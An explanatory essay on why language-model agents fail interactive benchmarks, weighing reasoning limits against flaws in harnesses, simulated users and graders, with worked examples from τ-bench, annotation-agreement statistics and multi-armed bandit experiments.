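# Why Language-Model Agents Fail in Interactive Tasks: Limits of Reasoning or Flaws in the Test

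## What an interactive test measures, and where a failure can arise

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out the actions it writes, such as running a search or changing a database entry. The model receives a description of the situation, generates an action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this loop of reasoning, acting and observing to a 2023 method named ReAct and finds that most current agents are built on it.

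The model needs other software, called the harness, to do any of this. The harness gives the model the instructions and earlier results, recognises when the model's output is a command, carries out the command and returns the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

Researchers test agents in simulated versions of the places where people would use them, such as websites, code repositories and customer-service desks. Unlike in an exam, each action changes what the agent encounters next, and a run may take dozens of steps before it is scored. A run can fail because the model reasoned badly or because a tool, a simulated customer or the grader was at fault. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone, though it is natural to blame the model's reasoning.

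### A booking from New York to Seattle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at the company Sierra, is a test of this kind. In its airline part, the agent works for an imaginary airline whose database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. This database and the tools that reach it are the environment. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database. It also has a written policy, which requires it to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The policy also limits each reservation to one travel certificate and forbids moving a basic economy booking to another flight. The software does not enforce all of these rules. The flight-change tool will move a basic economy passenger if the agent calls it to do so, and the policy includes a warning about this.

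Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent. In one task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly from New York to Seattle on May 20 in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., at the lowest price, with three bags and no insurance. She would like to pay with two certificates, but if she can use only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The simulated customer is also instructed to reveal only what the agent asks about.

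GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, asked for a user ID and the trip details, looked up the customer's profile and searched for direct flights. It found two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and offered both. Only then did the customer mention the 11 a.m. limit. The agent searched again and found connections through Atlanta, two of which left late enough: one at 7 p.m. for $255 in total and the other at 6 p.m. for $261. The customer chose the cheaper one and asked to pay with both certificates. The agent replied that the airline accepts only one per reservation and proposed using the $250 certificate and charging $5 to the card. The customer agreed. The agent called the booking tool and reported the result, and the customer sent the signal that ends the conversation. This took 11 actions out of a limit of 30, counting both messages and tool calls.

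Then the grader, a piece of code, compared the final database with the one the correct booking would have produced. They matched, so the run scored 1. In tasks where the customer also needs information, the grader searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The score is the product of the two checks, each 0 or 1, so there is no partial credit.

In this successful run, the agent got the number of bags right partly by luck, because it never asked the customer how many there were. It wrote down three, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, and the customer, whose instruction also said three, did not correct it.

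### Where the booking could have failed

The same task could have gone wrong in many places. The failures below are invented, but each fits the way the test works.

| Part of the test | What could go wrong in the Seattle booking |
|---|---|
| Model | It knows about the 11 a.m. limit and books the 1 a.m. flight anyway because it is cheapest |
| Harness | It cuts off the long search result, and the 7 p.m. flight never reaches the model |
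| Environment | The booking tool returns an error for a valid request |
| Simulated user | It leaves out the 11 a.m. limit and accepts the 1 a.m. flight |
| Step limit | The run reaches its thirtieth action while the agent is still collecting details |
| Task instruction | It names no card for the remaining $5, so two different bookings would suit the customer and the grader accepts one |
| Grader | Its reference booking charges for a bag that the policy makes free |

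Every row ends in a score of 0, and two leave the database in the same state. The record shows Mia Li on the 1 a.m. flight both when the model ignores the time limit and when the simulated customer never mentions it. The agent makes a bad decision in the first case but does what the customer asked in the second, and only the transcript shows which happened.

Simulated customers do stray from their instructions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) includes a conversation from the retail part of the same test in which the customer departs from the script in its first message. Yao and colleagues knew about this weakness and argue that it is not entirely a defect, because real customers are also vague and mistaken, and an agent has to cope with them. Their argument seems right when a customer agrees to a lamp without checking its features, but wrong when a customer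 asks for something other than what the grader expects, since the agent would then fail however skilled it was.

A failure can also have two causes at once. A model that received a truncated list of flights could have noticed that the list was cut off and searched again. If it didn't, we could call the failure a reasoning error or a harness error, depending on how much recovery we expect from a competent agent.

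### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions that connect an agent's ability to its score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A score is evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

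Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction. An agent may be able to pass a task without the ability being tested. Zhu and colleagues found that in the airline tasks, an agent that does nothing can pass when the right outcome is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. Or the task may be impossible, for example if the database has no seat left on the flight that the agent must book. A score of zero is then accurate, because the customer got no flight, but it gives no information about the agent.

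When outcome validity fails, the grade is wrong. The error is either a false failure, where a run did the task but scored 0, or a false pass, where a run did not do the task but scored 1. Yao and colleagues point out a way to get a false pass in their own test. An agent that changes the database without first getting the customer's consent violates the policy, but it leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asked.

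A task is broken if no agent can complete it as released or if its reference answer is wrong. Researchers can often correct a wrong reference answer and regrade the stored runs, but they have to rebuild an impossible task and run the agents again.

Much of the work of writing such a test is making sure that only one final state counts as correct. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and rewrote the instruction until they saw no remaining ambiguity. If they had not specified how Mia Li wants to pay, the simulated customer could have answered differently in each run. The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), has separate checks for the database, what the agent told the customer, criteria in ordinary language, and actions the agent had to take, so when an agent scores zero, a reader can at least see which check failed.

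### Success once and success every time

The usual summary of a test is the success rate, the share of runs that score 1. An airline also needs to know how consistently an agent succeeds, because thousands of customers will make the same request and each will expect it to work. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, still reports pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k, from programming tests, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

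If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Take four attempts with three successes. The success rate is 75%. One can pick two attempts out of four in six ways, and in three of those pairs both attempts succeeded, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. All four attempts did not succeed, so pass^4 is zero. Meanwhile pass@2 is 100%, since with a single failure every pair contains a success.

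The measure can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Both have a success rate of 50%. But pass^8, which requires eight successes in a row on the same task, is 50% for the first agent and (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%, for the second.

This gives a weak first hint about causes. If a task fails on every attempt, the cause is likely to be something fixed, which might equally be a missing ability or a wrong reference answer. Occasional failure suggests that something varies between attempts, though not necessarily the agent. In their main runs, Yao and colleagues set the randomness of the agent's output to zero and that of the simulated customer to one, so much of the variation presumably began with the customer's wording. An agent ought to handle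 the same request in different words, but a low pass^k could also come from a customer who sometimes makes a different request.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. For example, someone who knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam" may still say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident.

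Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how separating performance from competence helped researchers study other minds. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But in puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, apparently surprised. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more credible that chimpanzees lack the ability for language itself, not just for speech.

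Elephants are a mixed case. They had done badly on problems that required using a stick to reach food, and Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, saw the same with three elephants at the zoo in Washington. The researchers then gave a seven-year-old male a large plastic cube. In the seventh session he rolled it under the hanging fruit, stood on it and ate. Foerder and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the tests, because an elephant that grips a stick with its trunk can no longer use the tip to smell and feel for the food. However, the two adult females had a tub to stand on and never moved it to reach the food, so they failed the better test too.

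Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without referring to what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the mistake of reading every failure as a missing capacity "auxiliary oversight". One of their examples is a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet. Models did worse than with the ordinary alphabet, and some researchers concluded that models cannot reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do unreliably without a code tool, so the failures may reflect a weakness in counting. Millière and Rathkopf add that limits on computation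 can also cause failure, since a model may fail when it has to answer at once but solve the same problem when it can write out more intermediate steps. Agents face the first kind of obstacle when a harness requires an exact command format, and the second when it cuts short the model's reasoning.

The argument can turn into an excuse, because someone can always suppose that an unknown obstacle hid the ability. It becomes an explanation when someone names the obstacle, because it can then be removed to see whether performance recovers, as happened with the cube but not with sign language. Whether something counts as an obstacle depends on what the test is for. For example, keeping track of a long policy is a distraction in an arithmetic test but a large part of an airline agent's job.

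### Two readings of low scores

On one reading, low agent scores reflect limits of reasoning. The best evidence for this is that the same failures recur across benchmarks. Albayaydh and colleagues bring together 27 papers on 19 benchmarks, in which agents repeatedly invent tool arguments, make plans that meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, and lose track of the goal as a run grows longer. Separate teams, with separate annotators, arrived at overlapping lists of these failures. A bug in an airline grader cannot make agents fail in the same way at planning holidays and repairing code. On this view, cleaning up every test would not help much either, because agents will face awkward tools and unclear requests from customers at work.

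The rival explanation is that low scores largely reflect flaws in the test. A run passes only if the harness, the tools, the simulated customer, the instruction and the grader all work, and where only one exact end state counts as success, almost any accident produces a zero. The recurrence of failures across benchmarks is also weaker evidence of limits in reasoning if the benchmarks share their design, and most agents run on the same basic loop. Albayaydh and colleagues themselves list measurement problems as one of their six groups of failures. Such flaws also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are broken, so that every agent scores 0 on them. The broken tasks make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, and half of the failures of an agent that fails 10.

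Limits of reasoning and flaws in the test could both lower scores on the same benchmark, in proportions that differ between models. Repairing the test while keeping the same model can help separate them, because scores should stay low if reasoning is the limit. Changes to the harness are harder to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an ability missing from the bare model may appear in the whole system. They give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which added steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Similarly, if an engineer writes a harness that blocks every booking that breaks the fare rules, and the airline scores go up, it is not obvious whether the engineer has removed an obstacle or done the reasoning for the model. An airline that only wants correct bookings can mostly ignore the difference, but a claim about what the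 model can do depends on it.

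## Failures found by reading agents' runs

The record of a run contains every message, action and result, so reading it is the obvious way to find out why an agent failed. The first large tests of agents used these records mainly to note how each run ended. AgentBench (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in eight environments, including a database, a card game and a web shop. It labelled each run as finished or gave one of four reasons why it was not: the history became too long for the model to take in, the output broke the required format, the agent chose an action that the environment did not allow, or the agent used up its turns.

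Software can attach such labels without any judgement, so they are easy to apply and consistent. But they don't show why a run failed. An agent can use up its turns by going in circles, by working correctly but slowly, or by reloading a page that never opens. A run that ends normally with a wrong answer is just labelled as finished. Later researchers therefore read the agents' steps, at first by hand and increasingly with the help of another language model.

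### Malformed calls and guessed values

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The runs came from KAMI, a test of office work built at the company Kamiwaza, in which agents create files, copy lines out of long texts and answer questions from spreadsheets and databases. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, and each could make one tool call per round for 20 rounds.

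In one run, Granite had to create a folder and two empty files. It left out the last closing brace of its tool call, so the harness could not read the call and sent back a message asking for valid JSON, the format these calls use. Granite tried 19 more times, repeating the same text, changing other punctuation, and halfway through switching to a different tool, again without the brace. In the other 29 runs it did the task without trouble, so it could evidently write a valid call but failed here to recover from a mistake.

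Albayaydh and colleagues describe ToolScan (2024), which sorts errors of this kind into seven types: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, redundant calls, functions that do not exist, and output in an invalid format. Every model tested in ToolScan made errors of several types. A harness can catch an invented function, because there is nothing to run. It usually can't catch a wrong value in the right format, such as a valid date on which the customer does not want to fly, so the run continues with the error.

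NoisyToolBench (2024), which Albayaydh and colleagues also summarise, starts from the user's request rather than the agent's output. When a request lacked a value the tool required, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it.

In KAMI there was no user to ask, but the agent could look things up. Granite began its database tasks by querying a table named "orders", which did not exist. The real table was "enterprise_orders". In some runs Granite then looked up the table and column names, and in others it kept guessing column names until it ran out of rounds. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on the simplest of these tasks. Roig also tested a version that told the agent to inspect the database's structure first, and Granite succeeded in all 30 runs. This is good evidence that Granite had the ability but did not always use it unprompted.

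DeepSeek V3.1 made a more worrying kind of guess when some questions asked for figures on a company that was not in the database. In some runs, the model established that the company was missing, then reported the figures of another company with a similar name. In others, it dropped the company from the query and counted every company. A hint to inspect the database's structure first and to answer 0 for a missing company raised its success rate from 53% to 88%, averaged over eight batches of 30 runs. The original task had not specified an answer for missing companies, so some of the improvement probably came from a clearer task, although reporting another company's figures is a mistake under any rule.

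### Losing the goal and settling too early

An agent can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. In some database runs, Granite found the right table, failed to find the column for the region, and then dropped the region from the query. It reported orders for the whole country as if they answered a question about one region.

Long histories seem to make this worse. Albayaydh and colleagues cite work on web agents in which the success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history of interaction. The model could still read the relevant information. The researchers who examined those runs attributed the failures mainly to agents losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops.

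*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments whose rules the agent has to discover. In Turn On Lights, the agent has 200 steps to get all the lights on, switching one at a time. A light responds only when other lights meet a hidden condition. For example, light 3 may need light 2 to be on and light 1 to be off. The agent sees which lights are on and gets a general failure message when a switch does nothing. The other three environments involve trading shares, running a power grid whose wind and solar output follows hidden cycles, and repairing a software project whose packages conflict.

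Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in most of their tests. In 38 they found limited exploration, meaning the agent settled on a strategy without systematically testing alternatives. For example, an agent might switch on light 2, find that light 3 now works, and conclude that only light 2 mattered, without checking whether light 1 also had to be off. In 27 runs the agent gathered the relevant information but did not use it later. In 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite clear feedback. Only 2 showed an inability to plan. The counts total 80 because many runs received more than one label.

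A separate comparison supports labeling these failures as exploration failures. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the hidden rules, its success rate rose from 44% to 100% in Turn On Lights and from 66% to 97% in the software project, and its trading profit doubled. They conclude that models are good at applying rules and poor at discovering them. In the power grid task, however, Gemini's success rate fell from 30% to 17% when it was given the rules, and GPT-5's fell from 23% to 13%. With 30 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that knowing the rules helped. Small controlled games, in which researchers can calculate the best choice, test exploration more directly.

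I would put less weight on the memory label, because the harness itself removed part of the agent's memory.

The prompts kept past actions and their results but left out the model's earlier reasoning, so an agent that had worked out a rule at step 20 had to work it out again at step 21. This would presumably make even a person look forgetful. In the power grid, the harness also kept only the latest 40 days, while the hidden cycles last 15 to 25 days.

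Xu and colleagues varied the length of the history in the software project. Gemini succeeded in 66% of runs with 200 turns of history, 70% with 150, 77% with 100 and 71% with 50. They infer that agents cannot reason well over very long histories. But the runs stopped after 120 steps. If a turn is a step, the 150-turn and 200-turn settings were identical, and the four-point difference between them is noise. The 11-point gain from cutting the history from 200 turns to 100 is then weaker evidence for their inference than it appears.

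### Stopping early and failing to check

In a harder database task, Granite retrieved the full list of tables, reported that a table named "order_items" was missing, wrote an empty answer and stopped, although the database contained all the data the task required. Roig found this pattern in 4 of Granite's 11 failures on the task.

Failure to check results was more common. Granite would filter for a region called "SW" without looking at how the database spelled its regions, get zero orders and report zero. DeepSeek V3.1 did better on one database task, looking up the existing region codes in 27 of 30 runs and succeeding in all 30. But it failed 10 of 30 runs on a spreadsheet task, and in every failed run it previewed only a few lines of each file and then guessed or misread the values to filter on. This inconsistency makes it hard to say that the model has or lacks the ability to check its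 assumptions.

Some of these spreadsheet failures also depend on how one reads the task. DeepSeek took "East" to include the Northeast and Southeast, while the grader accepted only rows marked "East". In another task, it copied the right lines from a text but left out the full stops at the end, and failed three runs as a result. Both are errors under the test's rules, though few people would call the second a failure of reasoning.

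Reading only failed runs can also suggest the wrong cause. Granite's successful database runs began with the same wrong guesses about table names as its failed ones, but in the successful runs it then looked up the real names. Someone who read only the failures would find guessing in nearly all of them and might take it for the cause.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers sampled 500 successful debates between agents as well as failed ones, and labelled the successes using a prompt that didn't reveal the outcome. An error that is equally common in both groups is a poor explanation of failure.

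### An audit that first asked whether the agent had failed

All of these studies largely accepted the benchmark's scores. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked such scores in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. In July 2026 they sampled 158 stored runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, used eight to calibrate their labelling rules and audited the other 150. Each record included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

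The annotators first chose one of four verdicts: genuine failure, false failure, broken task, or unclear evidence. They then diagnosed only the genuine failures, so a fault in the benchmark could not count against the agent.

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. They disagreed about the verdict or the diagnosis in 74. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Dong and colleagues used the groups' label when the two groups agreed and a majority vote when they didn't. For the 46 runs labelled only by the models, they kept the models' shared label.

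| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Genuine failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software on a virtual machine | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Copies of a shop, a forum and other sites | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Forms and records in business software | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
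| AssistantBench | Questions to answer on the open web | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

False failures made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks made up 4.7%, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

The causes differed between benchmarks. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader's text matching rejected the answer. An OSWorld task required an agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. An agent looking for a restaurant for AssistantBench met an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on Google. Dong and colleagues also use cases like these to make recommendations for benchmark builders.

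The overall rate applies only to this mix of benchmarks. Dong and colleagues stress that the samples from individual benchmarks are small. They found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs, for example, but by the same statistical method the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Because they looked only at recorded failures, they could not find false passes, so we can't tell from the audit whether the benchmarks' success rates are too low or too high overall.

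### Diagnosing the 122 genuine failures

For the diagnosis, Dong and colleagues adapted MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 list of failures in systems where several agents work together. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, Cemri's team examined seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and described 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from faulty checking or stopping at the wrong time.

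A single agent has no other agents to misunderstand, so Dong and colleagues removed some categories of failure and reinterpreted others. For example, the category for information that one agent withholds from another now covers information that a single agent loses between steps. They also included errors in finding the right button or field on a screen. The resulting classification has three tiers.

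| Tier | Diagnosis | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaking the instructions | 18 |
| | Looping without a workable alternative plan | 20 |
| | Relying on a feature that does not exist | 5 |
| Execution | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Using invalid tool arguments or hitting a limit of the available actions | 6 |
| | Losing information from earlier steps | 2 |
| Checking | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 |
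| | Stopping too soon | 8 |
| | Missing or wrong verification | 4 |
| Other | Outside the three tiers | 6 |
| | Ambiguous between tiers | 8 |

Of the genuine failures, 39% are in checking, 35% in planning and 14% in execution. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

Each run was classified by the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful, even if a later one was more obvious. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction, opens the wrong file and then clicks a broken button until it runs out of steps. The clicking takes up most of the record, but the run would have failed even if the button had worked, so it is classified as a planning failure. This rule is sensible because it identifies the error whose correction could have changed the outcome.

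It is also hard to apply, because the annotator has to decide which mistakes the agent could still have recovered from, and the record contains only what the agent did. For example, Granite guessed a table name and never looked up the right one, and it seems defensible to call either the guess or the failure to look the decisive error.

The rule for repetition has the same problem. Dong and colleagues count a loop as a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with an alternative, and as a checking failure if it has a workable plan but does not notice that its action had no effect. The two look the same on the screen, and together they account for 56 of the 122 failures. If annotators moved three runs from "repeating an action that has no effect" to "looping", planning would overtake checking as the largest tier. The finding that execution errors are comparatively rare is much more secure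 than the ranking of planning and checking.

The 35% for planning here and the 4% in OdysseyArena also don't show that computer-use agents plan worse, because the two papers categorize failures differently. OdysseyArena gives repetition its own category, while Dong and colleagues put some of it under planning, together with failures to follow instructions.

### When "reasoning deficit" means everything else

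In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models on seven benchmarks through the same harness and used a language model to label the failures. Three of their six categories concern the agent's decisions: output that the harness cannot parse, tool calls that name a nonexistent tool or have invalid arguments, and "reasoning deficit". The other three are for runs that hit the limit on steps, time or text.

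The mix of failure labels differed widely between models. Reasoning deficit made up 72% of the labels for Qwen3-235B, 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, 49% for GPT-5-mini and 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's most common label was parsing failure, at 38%, compared with 17% for Gemini. The step limit accounted for 32% of GPT-5-mini's labels and about 25% of DeepSeek's. Timeouts and text limits were below 5% for every model.

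These are shares of labels, and a run can have several. Two models could each fail 100 runs, 60 of them with a reasoning deficit, and still have different shares. The first model's share is 60% if each of its runs has one label, while the second's is 40% if its runs have 150 labels in total because many also hit the step limit. The two models reason equally badly, but the lower share makes reasoning look like a smaller problem for the second. Similarly, a model that rarely makes formatting errors will have a larger share of reasoning deficits even if its reasoning is no worse.

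A reasoning deficit is defined as an action that is valid in form but does not logically fit the goal. The other five categories mostly leave a visible trace, such as an error message or an exhausted counter. There is no category for a broken task, a blocked page, a wrong reference answer or an unclear case, so a failed run without such a trace can only be labelled a reasoning deficit.

In their case studies of UniACE, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent whose answer to the same question changed with the web content it could read. The question asked for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent correctly identified China and searched for the Forbes ranking. The live search returned an outdated extract naming Zhong Shanshan, so the agent gave that name instead of the reference answer, Zhang Yiming. When the agent had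 to open pages itself, Forbes repeatedly refused access, and the agent gave a third name from the one relevant article it could read in full. With stored copies of the right pages, it answered correctly.

In the first answer, the agent's steps followed sensibly from what it had found, but the search results were out of date. This could be called a failure of reasoning, since a careful researcher might have checked the date of the extract, but readers could not tell from that label that the search results were outdated.

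*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "reasoning failure" even more broadly, to include responses that depart significantly from expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. By that definition, most wrong answers are reasoning failures. This works for a survey of many kinds of error, but it doesn't distinguish bad reasoning from bad information.

How a failure is labelled depends heavily on the list of categories used. In AgentBench, the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times would probably count as having used up its turns. The UniACE labels would be a step limit, a reasoning deficit or both. Xu and colleagues would call it stagnation, and Dong and colleagues called it a checking failure. Adding up failures across studies therefore requires matching categories from different lists, and the matches can be wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues merged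 more than 60 named categories into six groups: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of measurements. They treat overlap with MAST as support for this grouping, and match its categories to their groups for coordination and measurement. But MAST's verification category concerns agents that check their work badly, while their measurement group concerns benchmarks that score agents badly, so the overlap supports their grouping less than they suggest.

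### How far annotators agree

If a label describes something real about a run, two people who read the run separately should usually choose the same one. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

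Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label dominates. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of runs. But most runs were genuine failures, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. Kappa was therefore (0.927 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.71. For the diagnosis of why the agent failed, kappa was only 0.41. The models disagreed on 74 runs, but only about 11 of those disagreements were about the verdict.

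On the 104 runs that people also labelled, the two human groups agreed on the verdict with a kappa of 0.59, but pairs of one human group and one model reached only 0.19 to 0.32. These runs include every disagreement between the models, so agreement on ordinary runs should be higher. Still, the annotators differed in how many verdicts they considered wrong, from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The 15.3% figure for the whole sample depends on how Dong and colleagues combined these opinions, and its confidence interval reflects only the randomness of sampling runs.

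Annotators seem to agree more on where a run went wrong than on what kind of error it was. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each run. Their agreement (kappa) on the decisive step was 0.91 for customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and 0.67 for longer runs with more code. On both sets, agreement on one of the two labels for the type of error was only "fair", which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4.

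Language models also give different answers about which step was decisive. For *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies each tried to identify the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three chose the same step in 766 runs, about half. Two of the three agreed in another 346, and people had to review the remaining 384.

Models are attractive as annotators because a single study can contain tens of thousands of steps. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports that a model agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a particular error was present. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.54, because most errors are absent from most runs and annotators can often agree just by marking them absent. Agreement between the two humans was about as high. The model was therefore not clearly worse than a person, but deciding whether an error is present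 leaves a lot of room for opinion.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every one against the full record. Their agreement was high, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, but both started from the same draft, which probably made their answers more alike. Dong and colleagues hid the models' labels from people and got lower agreement, but their sample was also harder, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference comes from the draft.

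An annotator's verdicts also depend on the information it is given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. Both models detected fewer false failures, in which the agent had done the task but was marked as failing. The number fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. Studies based on text logs alone may therefore overcount agents' failures, at least when the work happens on a screen.

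In UniACE, the model that judged whether answers were correct reached a kappa of 0.95 with human labels. This agreement supports the scores, but it doesn't show how reliably a model can identify the cause of a failure, such as a reasoning deficit.

Some studies record how certain their diagnoses of failure are. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 95 failed runs and rated its confidence as high in 38, medium in 55 and low in 2. The researchers had excluded another run because its final answer turned out to be correct. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional work on real software, a model wrote a report on each failed task. It had to cite a file and field for every claim and separate confirmed errors from causes it had only inferred. However, to save money, the researchers told it to rely on a shorter log of the interaction and not open the full transcript.

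## Choosing under uncertainty in small controlled games

When annotators disagree about why a run failed, it is often because nobody can say what the best action would have been. Some researchers therefore test agents in games small enough for the best choice to be calculated. These games mostly test exploration, the most common weakness in the failed OdysseyArena runs.

### The multi-armed bandit

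The standard game is the multi-armed bandit. A player has several options, called arms, and each pays out at random around an unknown average. In each round the player picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. To earn as much as possible, the player has to both explore (try arms to learn about them) and exploit (choose the arm that has paid best).

Regret is the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Over T rounds it is

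R = Σ (μ* − μ_t), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ_t that of the arm chosen in round t. Suppose button A pays 1 point 60% of the time and button B pays 1 point 40% of the time. Each press of B then adds 0.2 to the regret.

A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses whichever has the higher average so far. If A gives 0 on its first press and B gives 1, the player presses B for the rest of the game. B's average may fall, but it can't reach 0 because B has already given a 1, and A's average stays at 0 because the player never presses it again. This happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games, and the resulting regret over 100 rounds is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8 points.

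The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the arm with the highest score, where

score = average payoff so far + √(C / n)

Here n is the number of times the player has tried the arm, and C sets how much the player explores. In theory C should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but C = 1 works well in practice. An untried arm has an infinite score, so the player tries every arm at least once. In the unlucky game above, the scores with C = 1 could develop like this:

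| Round | Button pressed | Payoff | A's score afterwards | B's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A, then B | 0, then 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 0.91 |

In round 5 the UCB player goes back to A. The greedy player would have stayed with B, because B's average of 0.33 is still higher than A's average of 0.

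### GPT-4 and the summarised history

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this game. The main version lasted 100 rounds and had five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The paper used 32 prompts, built from five two-way choices: whether the story was about buttons or advertisements, whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it listed every past result or gave a count and average for each button, whether the model chose one button or gave a probability for each, and whether it reasoned before answering.

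The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with the button story, the hint, the summarised results and a repeated reminder to reason step by step. With most other combinations, the model committed to one button too early. In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. A greedy player fails in this way in 48% of games and a UCB player in 2%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked for probabilities, GPT-4 tended to make the opposite mistake and press all the buttons about equally often until the end.

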